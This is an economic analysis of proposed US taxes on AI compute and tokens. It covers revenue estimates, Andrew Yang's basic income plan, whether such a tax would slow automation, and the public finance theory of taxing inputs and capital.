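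According to Friedman, the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages. Under a fixed charge per token, a company in California that answers customers in Mandarin would owe two or three times as much tax as one that does the same work in English. Irwin and colleagues want separate standard rates because of this gap. They are less worried about differences between tokenizers, because they think a tax would encourage companies to design more efficient ones. But putting more text in each token doesn't necessarily save much computing.

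Holtz-Eakin's objection is serious for Cuban's tax but much less so for Amodei's, because the government can collect 3 percent of a bill without defining a token. It would still have to determine which bills are for AI.

A tax on AI services is easy to calculate when a company sells only access to a language model, but harder when a software company adds an AI assistant to an office package that costs $40 a month. If the tax applies only to the assistant and the company values it at $10, a 3 percent tax is 30 cents, and the company has an incentive to say the assistant is free so that it owes nothing. If the tax applies to the whole package, it is $1.20, most of which falls on word processing and email.

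When the software company buys its tokens from a separate AI provider, the government can tax that purchase and ignore the office package. A company that makes both the model and the software has no such purchase to tax. Casar's token measure could still tax that company if it covers tokens that customers don't pay for separately. For a subscriber who uses tokens worth $8 a month at market prices, the company would owe 16 cents a month, even if it called the assistant free. The government could also use market prices to tax AI answers in a search engine that earns its money from advertisers.

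Faivre and Cen doubt that technical definitions of AI will last, because companies can relabel a product or redesign it slightly to fall outside them. They suggest judging companies partly by their own advertising, so that a firm that markets a product as AI pays the tax on AI. With a 3 percent tax, many companies would probably keep advertising their products as AI as long as it attracts customers, but a tax high enough to protect jobs would give them a good reason to call the same products something else.

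## How much a compute tax would raise, and Andrew Yang's plan to pay it out

Andrew Yang, who now heads the phone company Noble Mobile, wants Congress to adopt Amodei's 3 percent token tax and pay out the revenue in cash. In March 2026, a CNBC anchor asked him what the country should do about AI layoffs. In *Tax the Bots*, his blog post about the exchange, Yang argues that governments usually tax things they want less of, so a country that wants to preserve jobs should stop taxing labor and start taxing AI. He adds that Amodei's tax "could raise billions very quickly".

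The compute tax would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue. But Yang wants it to replace taxes on work and also fund a basic income, and each of those would cost trillions of dollars.

### Cash for everyone

In Hard Fork's *Tim Cook’s Legacy + The Future of U.B.I. With Andrew Yang* (2026), a New York Times podcast episode from April, Yang suggested paying every American about $1,200 a month and telling them that the money comes from the gains of AI. He expects people to think better of AI once the money reaches their bank accounts. By August he was proposing $15,000 for families, according to Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026). Paying that much every year to each of the roughly 135 million US households would cost about $2 trillion.

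Yang wants the money to bypass the general budget partly because he thinks government runs targeted programs badly. His example, in Miller's *Radical Proposal*, is a pandemic program that set aside $46.5 billion for renters and had distributed only 11 percent of it eight months later. The Next Web reported in June that he has since become less confident that Washington will deliver a basic income at all.

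Casar would spend the money on jobs instead. He told the New York Times that he finds "a small universal basic income for everyone dystopic", because Americans want to work and contribute (excerpted on TaxProf Blog). Yang had the same argument with Bernie Sanders in 2020, and Yang told Hard Fork that guaranteed government jobs would be "kind of paternalistic and dehumanizing". He agrees that a check can't replace the structure and purpose of a job, but hopes that people with a steady income will start businesses, nonprofits and clubs. That is plausible at $1,200 a month but much less so at $5, so the argument depends on how much the tax raises.

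### What it would take to stop taxing labor

In June, Yang told CNBC that almost half of what an employer spends on a young worker never reaches the worker, as Richmond (2026) reported in *AI CEO On CNBC*. But the costs he listed, 7 to 10 percent for payroll and unemployment taxes and 8 to 11 percent for health care, add up to at most 21 percent. Adding the worker's own taxes brings the total to about a third for someone like the $100,000 invoice clerk. Health insurance is also part of the worker's pay, though it isn't paid in cash.

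Individual income taxes raised $2.6 trillion in 2025, more than half of federal revenue, according to Angelo (2026), in *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it’s time to ‘stop taxing labor’*. Some of that came from taxes on investments and business profits. Bloomberg Government cites a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate that payroll taxes will raise $1.8 trillion in 2026, while corporate taxes will raise only $404 billion.

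Vinod Khosla suggests a more modest version, which would end income tax only for people who earn less than $100,000. Angelo reports that people earning $100,000 or less paid about 15 percent of all income tax, or roughly $390 billion.

Zak Kidd, a technology founder who wants to tax the tasks that humanoid robots perform, gives an example that helps explain why a tax on machines has trouble replacing a tax on wages. In his example, a hotel replaces a $28-an-hour housekeeper with a robot that costs $2 an hour. The employer and the housekeeper together pay $4.28 an hour in payroll taxes on her wage. A 10 percent tax on the robot's hourly cost would raise 20 cents. Recovering the full $4.28 would require a tax of 214 percent.

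Most of the hotel's $26 saving becomes profit or lower room prices. A tax on the robot's price collects almost none of that saving, but a tax on profits or consumer spending could collect some of it.

### The value-added tax of 2020

Yang's 2020 campaign proposed giving every adult $1,000 a month, funded by a 10 percent value-added tax (VAT) on consumer spending, as he explained in Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018). Under a VAT, every business charges tax on its sales and subtracts the tax it paid to its suppliers, so the 10 percent applies only once, to what consumers buy.

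A VAT alone usually takes a larger share of income from poor people than from rich people, because poor people spend most of what they earn. Santens, a basic income advocate who informally advised Yang, argues that the payment reverses this. An adult who spends $30,000 a year would pay at most $3,000 in VAT and receive $12,000. Only someone who spent more than $120,000 a year would pay more than they got back.

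American consumers spend more than $20 trillion a year. A 10 percent VAT on half of that would raise about $1 trillion, or roughly $310 a month for each adult. So the VAT couldn't have paid for the whole plan either, and Yang also relied on other taxes and on cuts to existing programs.

The hosts of Hard Fork contrasted Yang's VAT with a proposal from Alex Bores, a New York state legislator then running for Congress, to tax AI companies directly and pay a dividend if certain harms appear. Yang replied that "anything is a step in the right direction" and that all the ideas would move some of the gains to families. However, a tax on AI companies would apply to far less money than a VAT.

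### What 3, 5 and 10 percent would raise

The table applies three rates to three possible tax bases and divides the revenue among the roughly 270 million adults in the United States. The estimates don't yet account for changes in behavior caused by the tax.

| Tax base and assumed size | 3 percent | 5 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue, $200 billion a year | $6 billion ($22 per adult) | $10 billion ($37) | $20 billion ($74) |
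| Data center receipts, $300 billion a year | $9 billion ($33 per adult) | $15 billion ($56) | $30 billion ($111) |
| Hyperscalers' spending, $700 billion a year | $21 billion ($78 per adult) | $35 billion ($130) | $70 billion ($259) |

The $200 billion is an assumed round number. It is a little over five times the $37 billion a year that Microsoft's AI business was bringing in by the spring, according to Richmond. Readers can scale the first row up or down for a different number.

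The $300 billion is also a rough estimate. The model data center that the Cato Institute used to test Wyden's plan cost $1 billion and sold $220 million of services a year. At that ratio, two years of building at $700 billion a year would produce about $308 billion in annual receipts. The figure could be lower, since hyperscalers build partly abroad and Wyden would exempt some facilities. It could be higher, because AI servers wear out quickly and operators have to recover their cost sooner.

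The $700 billion figure comes from Wyden's staff. According to Lautz and colleagues, Goldman Sachs expects just a few hyperscalers to spend $581 billion in 2026. Alphabet and Amazon plan to spend about $390 billion of their own. This is the largest base in the table but probably the least dependable, because it depends on a construction boom. If the companies halve their building once they have enough data centers, the revenue falls by half, even if people use more AI than ever.

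The rows should not be added together, because they count some of the same money more than once. Suppose a customer pays an AI company $100, the AI company pays a data center $60 of that for computing, and the data center spends $30 of the $60 on new chips. The three tax bases add up to $190, but the customer paid only $100. If Congress taxed all three stages at 3 percent, it would collect $5.70, which is much the same as charging the customer 5.7 percent.

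The Treasury's net gain would also be smaller than the table shows. A company that pays an excise tax has less left for profits and wages, which the government also taxes. Congressional estimators usually subtract about a quarter for this reason, so the $21 billion in the bottom row would count as about $16 billion.

### Against $1,000 a month

Paying 270 million adults $1,000 a month would cost $3.24 trillion a year, about a tenth of the US economy. The economist Steve Fazzari put the cost of Yang's original plan lower, at "well over $2 trillion per year", but PolitiFact based that figure on about 210 million adults. Limiting the payment to citizens would lower the cost somewhat. Yang's newer version, $1,200 a month for every American, would cost about $4.9 trillion a year if it includes children.

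The largest amount in the table, $70 billion, would pay for about 2 percent of the $1,000-a-month plan, or $22 a month for each adult. Amodei's 3 percent tax on AI revenue would pay less than $2 a month. If Congress used the $70 billion to cut payroll taxes instead, the combined rate could fall from 15.3 to about 14.7 percent.

These numbers support Korinek's statement to the Journal that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money". Albrecht agrees and adds that raising the rate to make up for the small base would do great economic damage, since the damage from a tax grows with the square of its rate. By that rule, a 10 percent tax does about 11 times as much damage as a 3 percent tax, while raising at most 3.3 times as much money.

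The $6 billion from a 3 percent tax on AI revenue comes to only $22 per adult, but to about $31,000 for each of the 192,000 jobs a year that Goldman's April estimate attributed to AI. That larger sum could pay for a year of retraining or a substantial wage subsidy, if the government could tell which workers had lost their jobs to AI. Yang's renters' program shows that aid of this kind can reach people slowly. But his alternative, paying everyone, would give each person so little that it would hardly help someone who had lost a salary.

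In *Why universal basic income still can’t meet the challenges of an AI economy*, a Guardian analysis, Eduardo Porter argues that even the full basic income payment can't fix the inequalities that come from concentrated technology wealth.

### Estimates published in 2026

Lautz and colleagues made the most detailed estimate, but it is for Warner's bill on bonus depreciation, not a new tax. Their central estimate is that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over 2027 to 2036. They assume that half of otherwise eligible data centers do enough AI work to lose the tax break and that 10 percent keep it through environmental certification. They also assume that affected investment is $65 billion in 2027 and grows 20.5 percent a year through 2030. Their estimate falls to $17.5 billion with less favorable assumptions and rises to about $46.6 billion with more favorable ones.

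Because the bill mostly changes when companies pay, it would bring in $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036. Lautz and colleagues estimate a ten-year total of $18.2 billion, after allowing for the lower income and payroll taxes that a slightly smaller economy would yield. If much more than $65 billion of investment were affected, the early gains and later losses would both be larger.

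Leddy reports that Salinas projects her electricity tax would raise $1.76 billion a year. At 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, that implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which is what government researchers estimated that US data centers used in 2023. Data centers have multiplied since then, so the tax would probably raise more. Even double the projected revenue would come to about $13 a year for each adult. Mark Cuban's $10 billion from a charge on tokens would come to $37.

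Existing taxes may gain much more from AI than any of these. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn 2026), a Yale Budget Lab study, projects that rapid AI growth could add up to $216 billion to federal revenue by 2030, or 3.3 percent over the CBO's baseline. That is three times the largest amount in the table. Iselin and Nunn warn that the gain would be smaller if growth favors lightly taxed capital income.

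ITIF uses a similar argument against a compute tax. It calculates that labor's share of income, now about 57 percent, would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before total tax revenue declined, a drop that has never happened. This is a good answer to predictions that federal revenue is about to collapse. But revenue can keep growing and still fall short if many more people need unemployment benefits, and a slow decline in labor's share could cost the government a lot over 20 years without revenue falling in any single year.

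### If AI revenue grows, prices fall or use shrinks

Estimates based on AI revenue in 2026 may soon be out of date. Microsoft's AI business grew 123 percent in a year, and at that pace $200 billion in AI revenue would become nearly $1 trillion in two years. Yang's argument implies a similar figure, since he told CNBC that companies are spending about $1 trillion on AI infrastructure and can earn it back only by helping employers cut staff. On $1 trillion of revenue, a 3 percent tax would raise $30 billion, or $111 a year for each adult. A 10 percent tax would raise $100 billion, or about $31 a month for each adult.

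For a 10 percent tax to pay everyone $1,000 a month, AI companies would need $32.4 trillion in annual revenue, about as much as the whole US economy produces today. Yang might answer that AI will make the economy much larger. If the economy doubled and AI companies' revenue equaled a quarter of it, a 10 percent tax would raise about $1.6 trillion, enough for about half of the payment. A compute tax could then be a major source of revenue, though nearly any other tax could be too in an economy twice as large.

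If the price of AI dropped by 90 percent, customers would have to use ten times as much for a percentage tax to raise the same revenue. Revenue from a fixed charge per token would depend only on how much they used. Gordon and Patel point out that a tax on the computing used for training would raise less as training became more efficient.

The tax would also reduce AI use, which is the aim of supporters who want to slow automation. Suppose customers have a fixed budget of $200 billion and respond to the tax by buying less AI. With a 10 percent tax, about $182 billion would go to AI companies and $18 billion to the government, a modest drop from the $20 billion in the table.

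Raising the $3.24 trillion needed for a basic income from $200 billion of AI sales would take a tax of 1,620 percent, which would turn a $20 monthly subscription into a $344 one. If customers still spent only $200 billion in total, they would buy about $12 billion of AI at pre-tax prices. No tax rate could then raise more than $200 billion, or about $62 a month for each adult.

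## Whether a compute tax would slow automation: Simon Johnson's case

Simon Johnson told the Journal that a compute tax was worth considering as a way to slow automation. It would serve that purpose if employers avoided it by keeping their staff, even if it raised little money.

His fullest account of the problem is a paper he wrote with two MIT colleagues, *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). They accept that AI can automate a great deal of work, but argue that it could do just as much if used as a collaborator, by extending people's judgment, helping them learn skills faster and making new kinds of tasks possible. They say companies may invest too little in such tools because employers and developers don't always profit from what would help workers, past choices influence what developers build next, and much of the industry believes in automation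 for its own sake.

New tasks have historically made up for the work people lost to automation. In *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019), automation always lowers labor's share of what an industry produces, and new tasks that people do better than machines always raise it. US industry data suggested that employment had grown more slowly over the previous three decades partly because machines were displacing workers faster and fewer new tasks were appearing. On this view, slowing automation gives new tasks a chance to catch up and workers time to train for them.

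Johnson expects AI to replace many people who do fairly routine work. In July he told the South China Morning Post that office workers at the start of their careers were "definitely in the line of fire", along with people in information processing and compliance (Wong, 2026, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*). In banking, he said, AI can already handle much of the work of preparing statements, serving customers and adjusting accounts.

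The three economists' proposals in The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) are mostly about the direction of AI. They include grants, prize competitions, more AI expertise in government and a tax code that treats workers and machines more evenly. A compute tax would mainly affect the pace of AI. It would also raise the cost of the tools the economists want more of, since an assistant that helps a nurse diagnose illnesses runs on the same chips as a program that replaces a clerk.

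The tax could still shift AI use slightly toward helping workers rather than replacing them. Suppose an insurer can let AI handle a claim alone for $24, of which $20 is compute, or have a clerk handle it with an AI assistant for $25, of which $5 is compute. A 10 percent tax on compute raises the first cost to $26 and the second to $25.50, so the insurer keeps the clerk. This works only when helping a worker takes less compute than replacing one. That is probably common, but an AI assistant that searches thousands of medical images for a doctor could easily use more compute than a chatbot that answers billing questions.

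AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), which draws on a critique by the economist Joshua Gans, doubts that governments can steer AI at all, because AI's effects on jobs depend on millions of decisions by businesses. That objection is stronger against grants and prizes, which require officials to pick promising projects, than against a tax, which changes a price and leaves the decisions to employers.

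Anton Korinek has also worked on steering technology, in a 2025 paper with Joseph Stiglitz about directing innovation toward tools that make workers more productive. But someone can support steering without supporting a compute tax. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood list steering among the measures to take before AI displaces most workers, but leave compute taxes to the last stage of their plan because taxing compute earlier would discourage useful investment.

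### A task that costs $40

Suppose a worker does a task for $40 and AI can do it for $38. Of the $38, $30 pays for compute and the rest for software and checking the results. Without a tax, the employer saves $2 by switching to AI. A 10 percent tax on compute adds $3, so the AI costs $41 and the worker keeps the task.

The table compares this task with three others that a worker would also do for $40. The last column gives the tax rate at which the AI would cost as much as the worker.

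| Cost of AI before tax | Part that is compute | Cost after a 10 percent tax | Rate needed to reach $40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $38 | $30 | $41.00 | 7 percent |
| $38 | $10 | $39.00 | 20 percent |
| $30 | $24 | $32.40 | 42 percent |
| $5 | $4 | $5.40 | 875 percent |

A modest compute tax can protect a job only if AI is slightly cheaper than the worker and compute makes up most of the AI's cost. If the AI costs $5 and the tax adds 40 cents, an employer will still replace a worker who costs much more. Much of the routine work on Johnson's list may already be close to this situation, since an AI model can answer a simple customer question for a few cents. The tax could therefore give the least protection to the workers he worries about most.

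The best defense of the tax uses the same numbers. Keeping the worker wastes $2 per task when AI costs $38, compared with $35 when AI costs $5. Economists call replacing workers for such a small saving "so-so automation", because it puts people out of work without making the economy much more productive. Large savings can create jobs elsewhere as companies cut prices and sell more, but a $2 saving leaves very little to pass on to customers.

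### How much time the tax buys

As compute gets cheaper, AI eventually becomes cheaper than the worker even with the tax. In the first row of the table, untaxed AI is cheaper than the worker once the compute costs less than $32. With a 10 percent tax, the compute has to cost less than about $29 before tax. The tax therefore delays automation until compute prices fall by about another 9 percent.

A 10 percent tax would delay the automation of a task by about three months if compute prices fall by 30 percent a year, and by about seven weeks if they halve every year. If they fall as fast as David Friedman estimates token prices did, 200-fold in a year, the delay would be about a week. The same calculation applies to other tasks, so the tax would push back the whole schedule of automation by the same amount. With prices halving every year, a one-year delay would require a 100 percent tax, and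 a five-year delay a 3,100 percent tax.

If prices halved every year, a government would have to raise a 10 percent tax to 120 percent in the second year and 340 percent in the third to keep the price including tax from falling. A fixed charge per chip-hour or per token would not shrink as prices fell, but the tax on a given task would still fall once engineers found ways to do it with fewer chip-hours or tokens.

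Other obstacles may slow automation much more than a modest tax. Raghuram Rajan of the University of Chicago cites a Census Bureau survey from May in which only 37 percent of firms with at least 250 employees, and 20 percent of those with fewer than 20, used AI at all. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, he explains that companies struggle to fit AI into the way they work, and that many large ones are postponing hiring and firing decisions until the costs of AI become clearer. A tax could still sway some of those decisions.

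The size of the employer also matters, because adapting a model to a task often has a large one-time cost. In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues modeled this for computer vision, software that interprets images. They project that as compute gets cheaper, automation will reach 23 percent of firms by 2035, and that those firms will employ 60 percent of workers.

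If a compute tax also covers training, it would raise the cost per task more for small firms. Suppose a company pays $100,000 for the compute to adapt a model. A 10 percent tax adds $10,000, which is one cent per task for a company that does the task a million times and $2 per task for one that does it 5,000 times. The tax would therefore protect more jobs at small companies, unless they buy a ready-made service whose maker spreads the cost over many customers.

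### Optimal rates, from a subsidy to 100 percent

Economists have calculated how much a government should tax automation, but mostly for taxes on robots or on replacing workers. A compute tax is a cruder version of either, so those rates don't apply to it directly.

In a 2020 study of how the tax code treats workers and machines, Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo put the best automation tax at 10.15 percent if the rest of the tax code stays as it is, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). Companies would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent. For the $40 task, AI would have to cost less than about $36, so the worker would keep the task if AI cost $38 but lose it if AI cost $5. A compute tax would need a rate of about 14 percent to have the same effect where compute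 is four-fifths of the cost of AI, and a higher rate where compute is a smaller share.

The model predicts that this automation tax would raise employment by 1.14 percent, or about 1.8 million jobs in today's economy. Changing the taxes on labor and capital to their best levels would raise it by about 4 percent. The cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and the mid-2010s cost the government more than $162,000 for each job they created, whereas a payroll tax cut with the same total cost would have created jobs for less than $46,000 each. A lower capital tax combined with an automation tax would have cost $67,000 per job. Even in this model, which supports an automation tax, cutting taxes on work is the cheaper way to create jobs. The model's employment estimates changed a lot between draft and publication, so the ranking of these policies is more reliable than the exact figures.

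Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, arrive at a much higher rate for a different reason. In their model, workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces its staff also reduces other firms' sales. Suppose there are seven competing firms, a worker costs $40 per task and AI costs $12. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on what the seven firms sell. Each task moved to AI therefore costs the seven firms a combined $14 in sales. The firm that replaces the worker saves $28 and loses only $2 in sales, so it goes ahead, and its six rivals lose the other $12.

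Every firm faces the same choice, so under the paper's assumptions about how quickly automation gets harder, each automates 65 percent of its tasks. All seven would make more money if they all stopped at 35 percent, but none gains by stopping alone. The best tax equals the $12 loss that each replacement imposes on rivals, and in this case it doubles the cost of the AI. A basic income or a tax on profits would not change the incentive to automate, because neither affects what a firm gains by replacing one more worker.

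The result depends on displaced workers' lost spending not being replaced. In the basic version of the model, the firms' owners spend none of their extra profit on the firms' products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show in an extension that the problem shrinks when owners spend some of it. The model also has no central bank that could cut interest rates when spending falls. If displaced workers ended up in better-paid jobs, the best policy in the model would be to subsidize automation. Past layoffs have usually left workers with large and lasting pay losses, which supports a tax, but the $12 figure is an illustration, not an estimate for the US economy.

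Other economists focus on workers. In a 2025 model by Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi, workers who lose their jobs can't borrow enough to get by while they move into other work, and companies ignore this hardship when they decide to automate. A 2023 paper by Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning justifies a tax by its effect on inequality.

Concern about inequality can also lead to a subsidy for AI. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), the government redistributes income but must keep better-paid people from working less to qualify for help. While office workers are better paid, the government should subsidize AI, because AI competes with them and narrows the pay gap, which makes redistribution easier. Once AI lowers their pay so much that they start considering manual jobs, the government should tax AI and subsidize manual work. The model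 gives no rates. Since office work still generally pays more than manual work in the United States, the model probably implies a subsidy for now, the opposite of what Johnson has in mind.

A 2022 model by Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles best fits Johnson's idea of buying time. As Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas summarize it, the optimal robot tax falls to zero as the displaced generation retires and new workers choose occupations knowing what machines can do. The July 2026 preprint *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* found that the optimal robot tax for the US economy was zero in its main scenario. The two results are compatible because the preprint compares the economy before and after it has fully adjusted, while the case for a temporary tax is about the years in between.

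A 10 percent tax on compute would delay the replacement of a 45-year-old claims clerk by weeks or months. The clerk has about 20 years left until retirement, and retraining for a new occupation can take one or two years. To give the clerk enough time even to retrain, the tax would probably have to be over 100 percent, and it would have to apply to every other use of compute as well.

### Restrepo's objection and narrower taxes

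Restrepo objected to that breadth. Albrecht quotes his question to the Journal: "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" A laboratory that spends $10 million a year on compute to screen possible drugs would owe $1 million under a 10 percent tax. No chemist could test billions of molecules by hand, so the tax would lead the laboratory to screen fewer molecules without saving anyone's job.

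Restrepo's own research gives a more general version of the objection. In a draft of the 2020 study, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo distinguish between automating one more task and using more machines for tasks that are already automated. The first displaces workers and may add little to productivity, but the second raises the demand for labor because it makes the other tasks more valuable. For example, if better fraud detection lets a bank open more accounts, the bank needs more people to advise customers. A compute tax would discourage this use of machines as well as the automation of new tasks.

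Congress could exempt drug discovery by name, but Albrecht asks whether climate modeling and national security would come next, and warns that every exemption would attract lobbyists. A rule based on what the AI replaces would fit the models better, but the tax office would have to know which tasks a person would otherwise have done, a difficulty that also hurt the robot tax in 2017. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think governments could estimate this from payroll and purchasing records. Those records could show that an insurer bought more AI while employing fewer clerks, but not whether the AI caused the reduction.

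Korinek and Lockwood suggest limiting token taxes to final consumers, which would spare the drug laboratory. But it would also spare the insurer that replaces its clerks, because the insurer is a business customer too. Their version is therefore useless for slowing automation, although they designed it to raise money rather than protect jobs. The design that Faivre and Cen discuss makes more sense for protecting jobs. They would tax companies' use of AI, because that use displaces workers, and they expect even a small tax to make employers think harder about when to use it. However, the laboratory would still have to pay this tax.

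Rajan's proposal comes closest to avoiding this problem. It would tax every company's tokens at a low rate that rises gradually, and give a tax credit to companies that train their workers. A company could use a third of the credit for each year that the worker stays employed, even at a different firm. The government could require companies to use the credit only against their token tax. Suppose the drug laboratory owes $300,000 in token tax and earns a $3,000 credit for each of the 100 people it trains. If all 100 stay employed for three years, its bill falls by $100,000 in each of those years.

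This way, the tax office needs to check only training and employment and doesn't have to judge what the AI is for. But a laboratory with ten scientists and a huge computing bill would get little relief, companies might label routine meetings as training, and an insurer would get relief for training people it was going to keep anyway. Still, the relief gives employers a reason to prepare workers for other jobs, which a tax alone does not.

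### The tax collects from the jobs it fails to protect

In August 2026, Gordon and Patel argued that the goals of slowing AI and raising revenue conflict. Suppose an economy has 100 of the $40 tasks. For ten of them, AI costs $38, including $30 of compute, and for the other 90 it costs $5, including $4 of compute. A 10 percent compute tax would raise AI's cost on the first ten to $41, so employers would keep workers for them. The tax would then raise $36, all of it from tasks that people no longer do, compared with $66 if employers used AI for everything.

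At 800 percent, the tax would collect $2,880 but protect only the same ten jobs. Above 875 percent, it would protect all 100 jobs and collect nothing. Real employers differ from one another much more than those in this example, so revenue and the number of jobs protected would change gradually as the rate rose.

Gordon and Patel find the same conflict in the leading proposals. A tax on training compute discourages the work that makes models better, and its base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A token tax applies to productive and wasteful uses alike. A tax on windfall profits wouldn't discourage anyone from using AI, so it could raise money without slowing automation, but such profits are hard to identify and may be years away.

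The conflict is smaller when measured by the Treasury's total revenue rather than by compute tax revenue alone. At the rates that apply to the $100,000 invoice clerk, a worker and employer together pay about $9.40 in payroll and income tax on a $40 task. The ten workers who keep their tasks therefore bring in $94, more than the $30 of compute tax the government gives up on those tasks. This is a gain only if those workers would otherwise be out of work, since people who quickly find similar jobs pay similar taxes there.

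That extra money would arrive as ordinary payroll and income tax, and much of it is already committed to Social Security and Medicare. A retraining fund that depended on the compute tax, as in Gates's plan, would get none of it. If the tax kept many people in their jobs, the fund would be small, but fewer people would need it. If AI became so cheap that the tax no longer deterred employers from automating, many more people would need retraining, and a percentage tax might not raise enough to pay for it.

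## What tax theory says: Anton Korinek's two stages and the case against taxing inputs

A government that wants revenue more than it wants to slow automation still has to decide whether compute is a good thing to tax. Public finance economists usually judge a tax by how much it harms people beyond the money it collects. By that standard, two well-known results count against taxing computing equipment. One is that governments should not tax what businesses buy from each other, and the other is that they should not tax the return that savers need before they will invest. Both results depend on premises that a supporter of the tax can dispute.

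### A tax on what businesses buy

Suppose an accounting firm charges a customer $100 to prepare a tax return. The firm pays an AI company $60 to do most of the work, and the AI company pays a data center $40 of that for compute. A 10 percent tax on compute adds $4 to the data center's price. If each company passes on the extra cost, the customer pays $104. A 4 percent tax on the customer's bill would also raise $4 and bring the total to $104.

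The two taxes have different effects if the AI company has another way to do the work. Suppose it can replace the $40 of compute with $42 of human labor. Under the compute tax, compute costs $44, so the company hires people. The customer pays $102, the government collects nothing, and the work costs $2 more than it would have without the tax. Under the tax on the finished return, the company keeps buying compute for $40 and the government gets its $4. Economists count the extra $2 as waste, although someone who wants to slow automation may think it is worth spending to keep a job.

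Diamond and Mirrlees proved a general version of this in *Optimal Taxation and Public Production I* (1971). A government with perfect tools would charge each person a fixed sum suited to their circumstances, which would not distort anyone's choices. Real governments have to tax purchases and wages, which changes what people buy and how much they work. Diamond and Mirrlees showed that these governments generally still shouldn't make production less efficient, as long as they set their other taxes as well as they can. In practice, that means taxing what firms sell to consumers but not what they sell to each other.

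The proof assumes that firms earn no pure profit, or that the government takes whatever profit they earn. Without profits, firms have to pass a tax on inputs on to consumers through prices, so the government might as well tax consumers directly. But a chipmaker with few rivals could pay part of the tax out of its profits, and a tax on consumers would not have the same effect.

The proof also assumes that the government can set a separate tax rate for everything people buy and sell, including each kind of labor. In practice, Congress can't tax claims clerks at one rate and plumbers at another. If AI lowers clerks' pay and the income tax can't make up for it, taxing the AI may be the next-best way to help them. Jacobs (2015) found in *Optimal Inefficient Production* that the result generally fails when people produce things with different technologies. Korinek's work on steering technology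 also allows an exception for machines that replace workers, when redistribution is costly.

Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, relies heavily on the 1971 result. He compares a compute tax to a tariff on car parts, which he says can grow from 10 percent to 30 percent by the time the car is finished. In the accounting example, a 10 percent tax charged once raises the final price by 4 percent, and couldn't raise it by more than 10 percent even if every company added its usual percentage markup. A tax compounds only if the government charges it again at later sales. The comparison is therefore too harsh on a one-time tax on chips, but it describes a real risk of a token tax that applies every time one business sells AI services to another.

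### A tax on the normal return

Data centers are also investments, funded by people's savings. At 5 percent a year, $100 in savings grows to $432 in 30 years. If the government takes 30 percent of each year's return, the saver earns 3.5 percent and ends up with $281, or 35 percent less. After one year, the loss is only 1.4 percent. A tax on the normal return is therefore a tax on future spending, and it gets heavier the longer people wait. A constant tax on consumption takes the same share in any year, so it doesn't encourage people to spend sooner.

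Korinek and Lockwood turn this into a reform that abolishes any tax on the normal return, replaces the revenue with a higher consumption tax, and adjusts the tax on wages so that an extra hour of work buys as much as before. In their model, the reform can make everyone better off. They acknowledge that an unexpected rise in the consumption tax also takes part of the wealth people already have, so a retiree who paid income tax while saving would have reason to object.

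Their argument draws on a 1976 theorem by Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz, which assumes, roughly, that people's preferences among things to buy, including whether to buy them now or later, don't depend on how much they work. Not all economists accept the conclusion. Peter Diamond, who helped prove the 1971 result, recommended taxing capital income in a 2011 paper with Emmanuel Saez, without calling for an exemption for the normal return.

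Taxing rent has a much better reputation, because rent is profit beyond what investors needed to go ahead. Suppose investors require a return of 6 percent a year, and two data centers each have $100 million of servers. One earns $6 million a year, and the other earns $30 million because it has a valuable exclusive contract. A tax on rent takes nothing from the first and could take most of the second's extra $24 million without making either a bad investment. A tax of 1 percent a year on servers takes $1 million from each. The first data center would then earn only 5 percent, so nobody would build it.

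The US tax code already favors the normal return, as the comparison of a clerk with servers showed. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) uses a Congressional Budget Office tax rate of about 6 percent for new equipment that earns only a normal return, and puts the rate on rent at about 28 percent for households in the top fifth by income. A compute tax would raise the lower rate for computing equipment only.

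Rent is hard to identify. Suppose ten AI companies each invest $1 billion, nine fail, and the tenth ends up with $15 billion. The winner seems to have $14 billion of rent, but the ten companies together made only $5 billion on their $10 billion investment. A 50 percent tax on the winner's profit would take $7 billion and leave the group with a loss. The tax would work if the government also refunded half of the other nine companies' losses, or $4.5 billion. Korinek and Lockwood think treating gains and losses equally is right in theory but difficult in practice. They also distinguish between taxing compute and taxing the companies that produce it. If a chipmaker earns monopoly profits, taxing those profits is efficient even though taxing its chips is not.

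### Stage 1: labor fades, but people still consume

Korinek and Lockwood ask how taxes should change if AI becomes able to do essentially all valuable work. They don't predict when that will happen, and they acknowledge demand for some human work may survive. In their first stage, labor loses its importance but people still consume most of what the economy produces.

A government that depends on taxing wages then has a problem, which Korinek and Lockwood express in a formula. Let α be capital's share of income, so that labor's share is 1−α. Let ε measure how strongly people's work responds to their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a tax that cuts take-home pay by 10 percent cuts work by about 5 percent. A higher tax rate takes more of each dollar of wages but reduces total wages, and revenue peaks at a rate of 1/(1+ε(1−α)). Multiplying that rate by labor's share gives the most that a labor tax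 can raise as a share of output:

(1−α) / (1+ε(1−α))

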